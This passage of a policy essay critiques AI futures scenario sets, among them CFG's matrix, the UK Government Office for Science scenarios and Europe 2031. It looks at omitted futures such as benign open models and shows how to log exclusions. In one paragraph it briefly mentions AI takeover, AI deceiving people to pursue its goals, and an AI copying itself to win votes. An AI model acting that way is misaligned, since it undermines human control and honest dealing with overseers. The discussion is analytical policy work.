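| **The law does not protect AI systems** | Companies may mistreat vast numbers of beings | AI remains a tool |

A government could not tell which column described its situation, so it would need policies that are tolerable in both. Legal protection is the more practical axis because anyone can observe it.

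CFG's reason for dropping the parameter seems too narrow, because AI rights could affect several other axes. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that more freedom for AI could speed up gradual disempowerment or make a takeover easier. More freedom could also give AI less reason to deceive people, since it could pursue its goals openly. Even an apparently fair rule, such as giving every copy of an AI system a vote, would give the most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

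### Social effects and other viewpoints

The Government Office for Science says that its axes do not explicitly focus on AI's effects on society. It suggests that users explore job satisfaction, job quality, loneliness, inequality, and participation in education and training. The narratives cover some of these effects, but the axis scores can be a poor guide to them. For instance, many young people rely on AI companions in both Slow Burn and Take-Off, which score 1 and 4 for adoption. A health ministry that used the adoption score to estimate loneliness would miss much of the problem in Slow Burn.

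The UK set also lacks a future in which people deliberately limit AI and do well as a result. AI stays limited in some of its scenarios, but because of shortages, technical obstacles or conflict. Its most hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", has much more capable AI. But the office says that progress could continue after a slowdown if companies found better ways to use existing systems. A scenario could therefore have countries agree to stop short of human-level AI and concentrate on specialised tools for medicine, energy and education. MIRI's Halt includes a similar agreement, but mainly to avoid extinction.

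Whether a future is hopeful also depends on where the reader lives. In "Augmented Growth", wealthier and more technologically advanced countries pull ahead in living standards and military power. A poorer country might prefer "Open Frontier", where businesses can adapt open models at little cost, even though it would face more cyberattacks and might depend on China. The Government Office for Science asks users to consider how people in other countries would view the scenarios, but writes mainly about the consequences for the UK.

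A poorer country might also need separate axes for AI adoption at home and adoption by its foreign customers. If it sells call-centre services abroad, it could lose many jobs because those customers adopt AI, even if hardly anyone at home uses it.

Experts from rich countries could easily overlook this. CFG acknowledges that its 20 experts may underrepresent some perspectives, and the organisations it lists beside their names are all in North America or Europe.

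### *Europe 2031* and the ban on open models

*Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario by investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, shows the effect of holding an important axis fixed. In the story, Europe fails to develop a competitive position in AI, and by 2031 its only options are to become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. Open-weight models might have offered a partial way out, but the United States and China have banned them.

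The scenario's ban on open models is possible, especially after a serious attack using one. But in 2026 Washington decided against banning Chinese models, and Beijing was funding their developers. If open models remained legal, European companies could run them on their own computers and would have to decide whether models a few months behind the frontier were good enough. The ban removes that choice from the scenario and makes access to American models look indispensable.

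The recommendations depend on this and other assumptions. The writers want Europe to partner with American cloud companies to host 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. In a critique on her Substack, Frederike Kaltheuner calculates that this would take about 55 gigawatts of capacity, compared with roughly 2 today, so Europe would have to almost double its capacity every year for five years. Running continuously, the data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024.

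These figures assume that global demand for this kind of computing grows tenfold. If it grew only fivefold, the same 15 per cent would be about 27 gigawatts. The hardware could in principle run open models too, but Kaltheuner says the size of the plan depends on demand for a few companies' closed models.

Kaltheuner shares the writers' sense of urgency, but she objects that they vividly describe the harm of ignoring their warning and leave out the harm of following it if their assumptions are false. In that case, Europe could spend billions, weaken democratic norms and become more dependent on American cloud companies.

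She does not show that the assumptions are false. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because data centres take years to build. Europe could reduce both risks by building in stages and checking before each stage whether demand has grown as expected and open models are still available.

### CFG's missing benign open models

CFG left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but to focus on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable. This makes sense for an agency that prepares for emergencies. But it could mislead a government deciding whether to restrict open models, because every scenario in the set with such models also includes large-scale misuse.

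Suppose a restriction is worth 20 points if misuse would otherwise occur, but costs 10 points in lost benefits if it would not. If $p$ is the chance of misuse, the expected gain is

$$20p - 10(1-p) = 30p - 10$$

The restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is above one in three. A government that planned only with the scenarios CFG selected would in effect treat that chance as 100 per cent and never consider a future in which the restriction does more harm than good.

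A scenario describing a benign future would also be useful for preventing misuse. The writer would have to explain why criminals had not done more damage with open models, perhaps because defenders had fixed the most dangerous software weaknesses first. A government could then ask whether it could make that happen.

### Checks for missing futures

Scenario builders should log every combination they remove and publish the log with the scenarios. The table below lists three of CFG's published exclusions and adds what could justify restoring each and which decision that might change.

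| Removed combination | CFG's reason | Possible grounds for restoring it | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Less relevant to policymakers | A reader has to weigh the benefits of open models against their risks | Whether to restrict open models |
| A US-China arms race without automated AI R&D | Implausible | Both governments start huge projects because they expect automated research | How soon to begin talks |
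| Neither automated AI R&D nor scalable alignment | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | Less capable AI causes serious damage | How strictly to regulate existing systems |

The log should also include questions whose answers are the same in every scenario. In *Europe 2031*, the ban on open models would be near the top of that list.

Builders can also check whether each proposal that people are already debating would make a difference in at least one cell. A plan to give every citizen a share of AI companies' profits has no clear place in a matrix of takeoff and alignment, because neither axis shows who receives the income. The same is true of a law against secret instructions to AI systems. If several serious proposals fit no cell, the set probably needs another axis.

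Outside reviewers can also find gaps. CFG at first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. After feedback, it added a second ending in which the rivals avoid direct conflict and the world stays divided for a long time.

Any small set of scenarios must leave out most futures. CFG, for instance, aimed for no more than ten scenarios from 512 combinations. Most omissions are harmless because the missing future would not change what anyone does. A hospital can probably use the same plan whether open models are four or five months behind closed ones.

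Leaving a future out of a set of scenarios matters if including it would change a decision that the user has to make now. A future in which open models prove benign could change a vote on restrictions, and the possibility of a coup could change who may use a company's unreleased systems. Gradual disempowerment could make a finance ministry worry about relying on taxes from AI companies. The ownership of asteroids might matter to a foreign ministry but hardly to a health ministry.

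Scenario builders should also give priority to missing futures that people must prepare for early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that aligned superintelligence could help people solve some problems later, but that others will arise before it exists or will need early preparation. For example, countries might agree to share power while nobody knows who will lead, but a country that already dominates the world would have little reason to sign.
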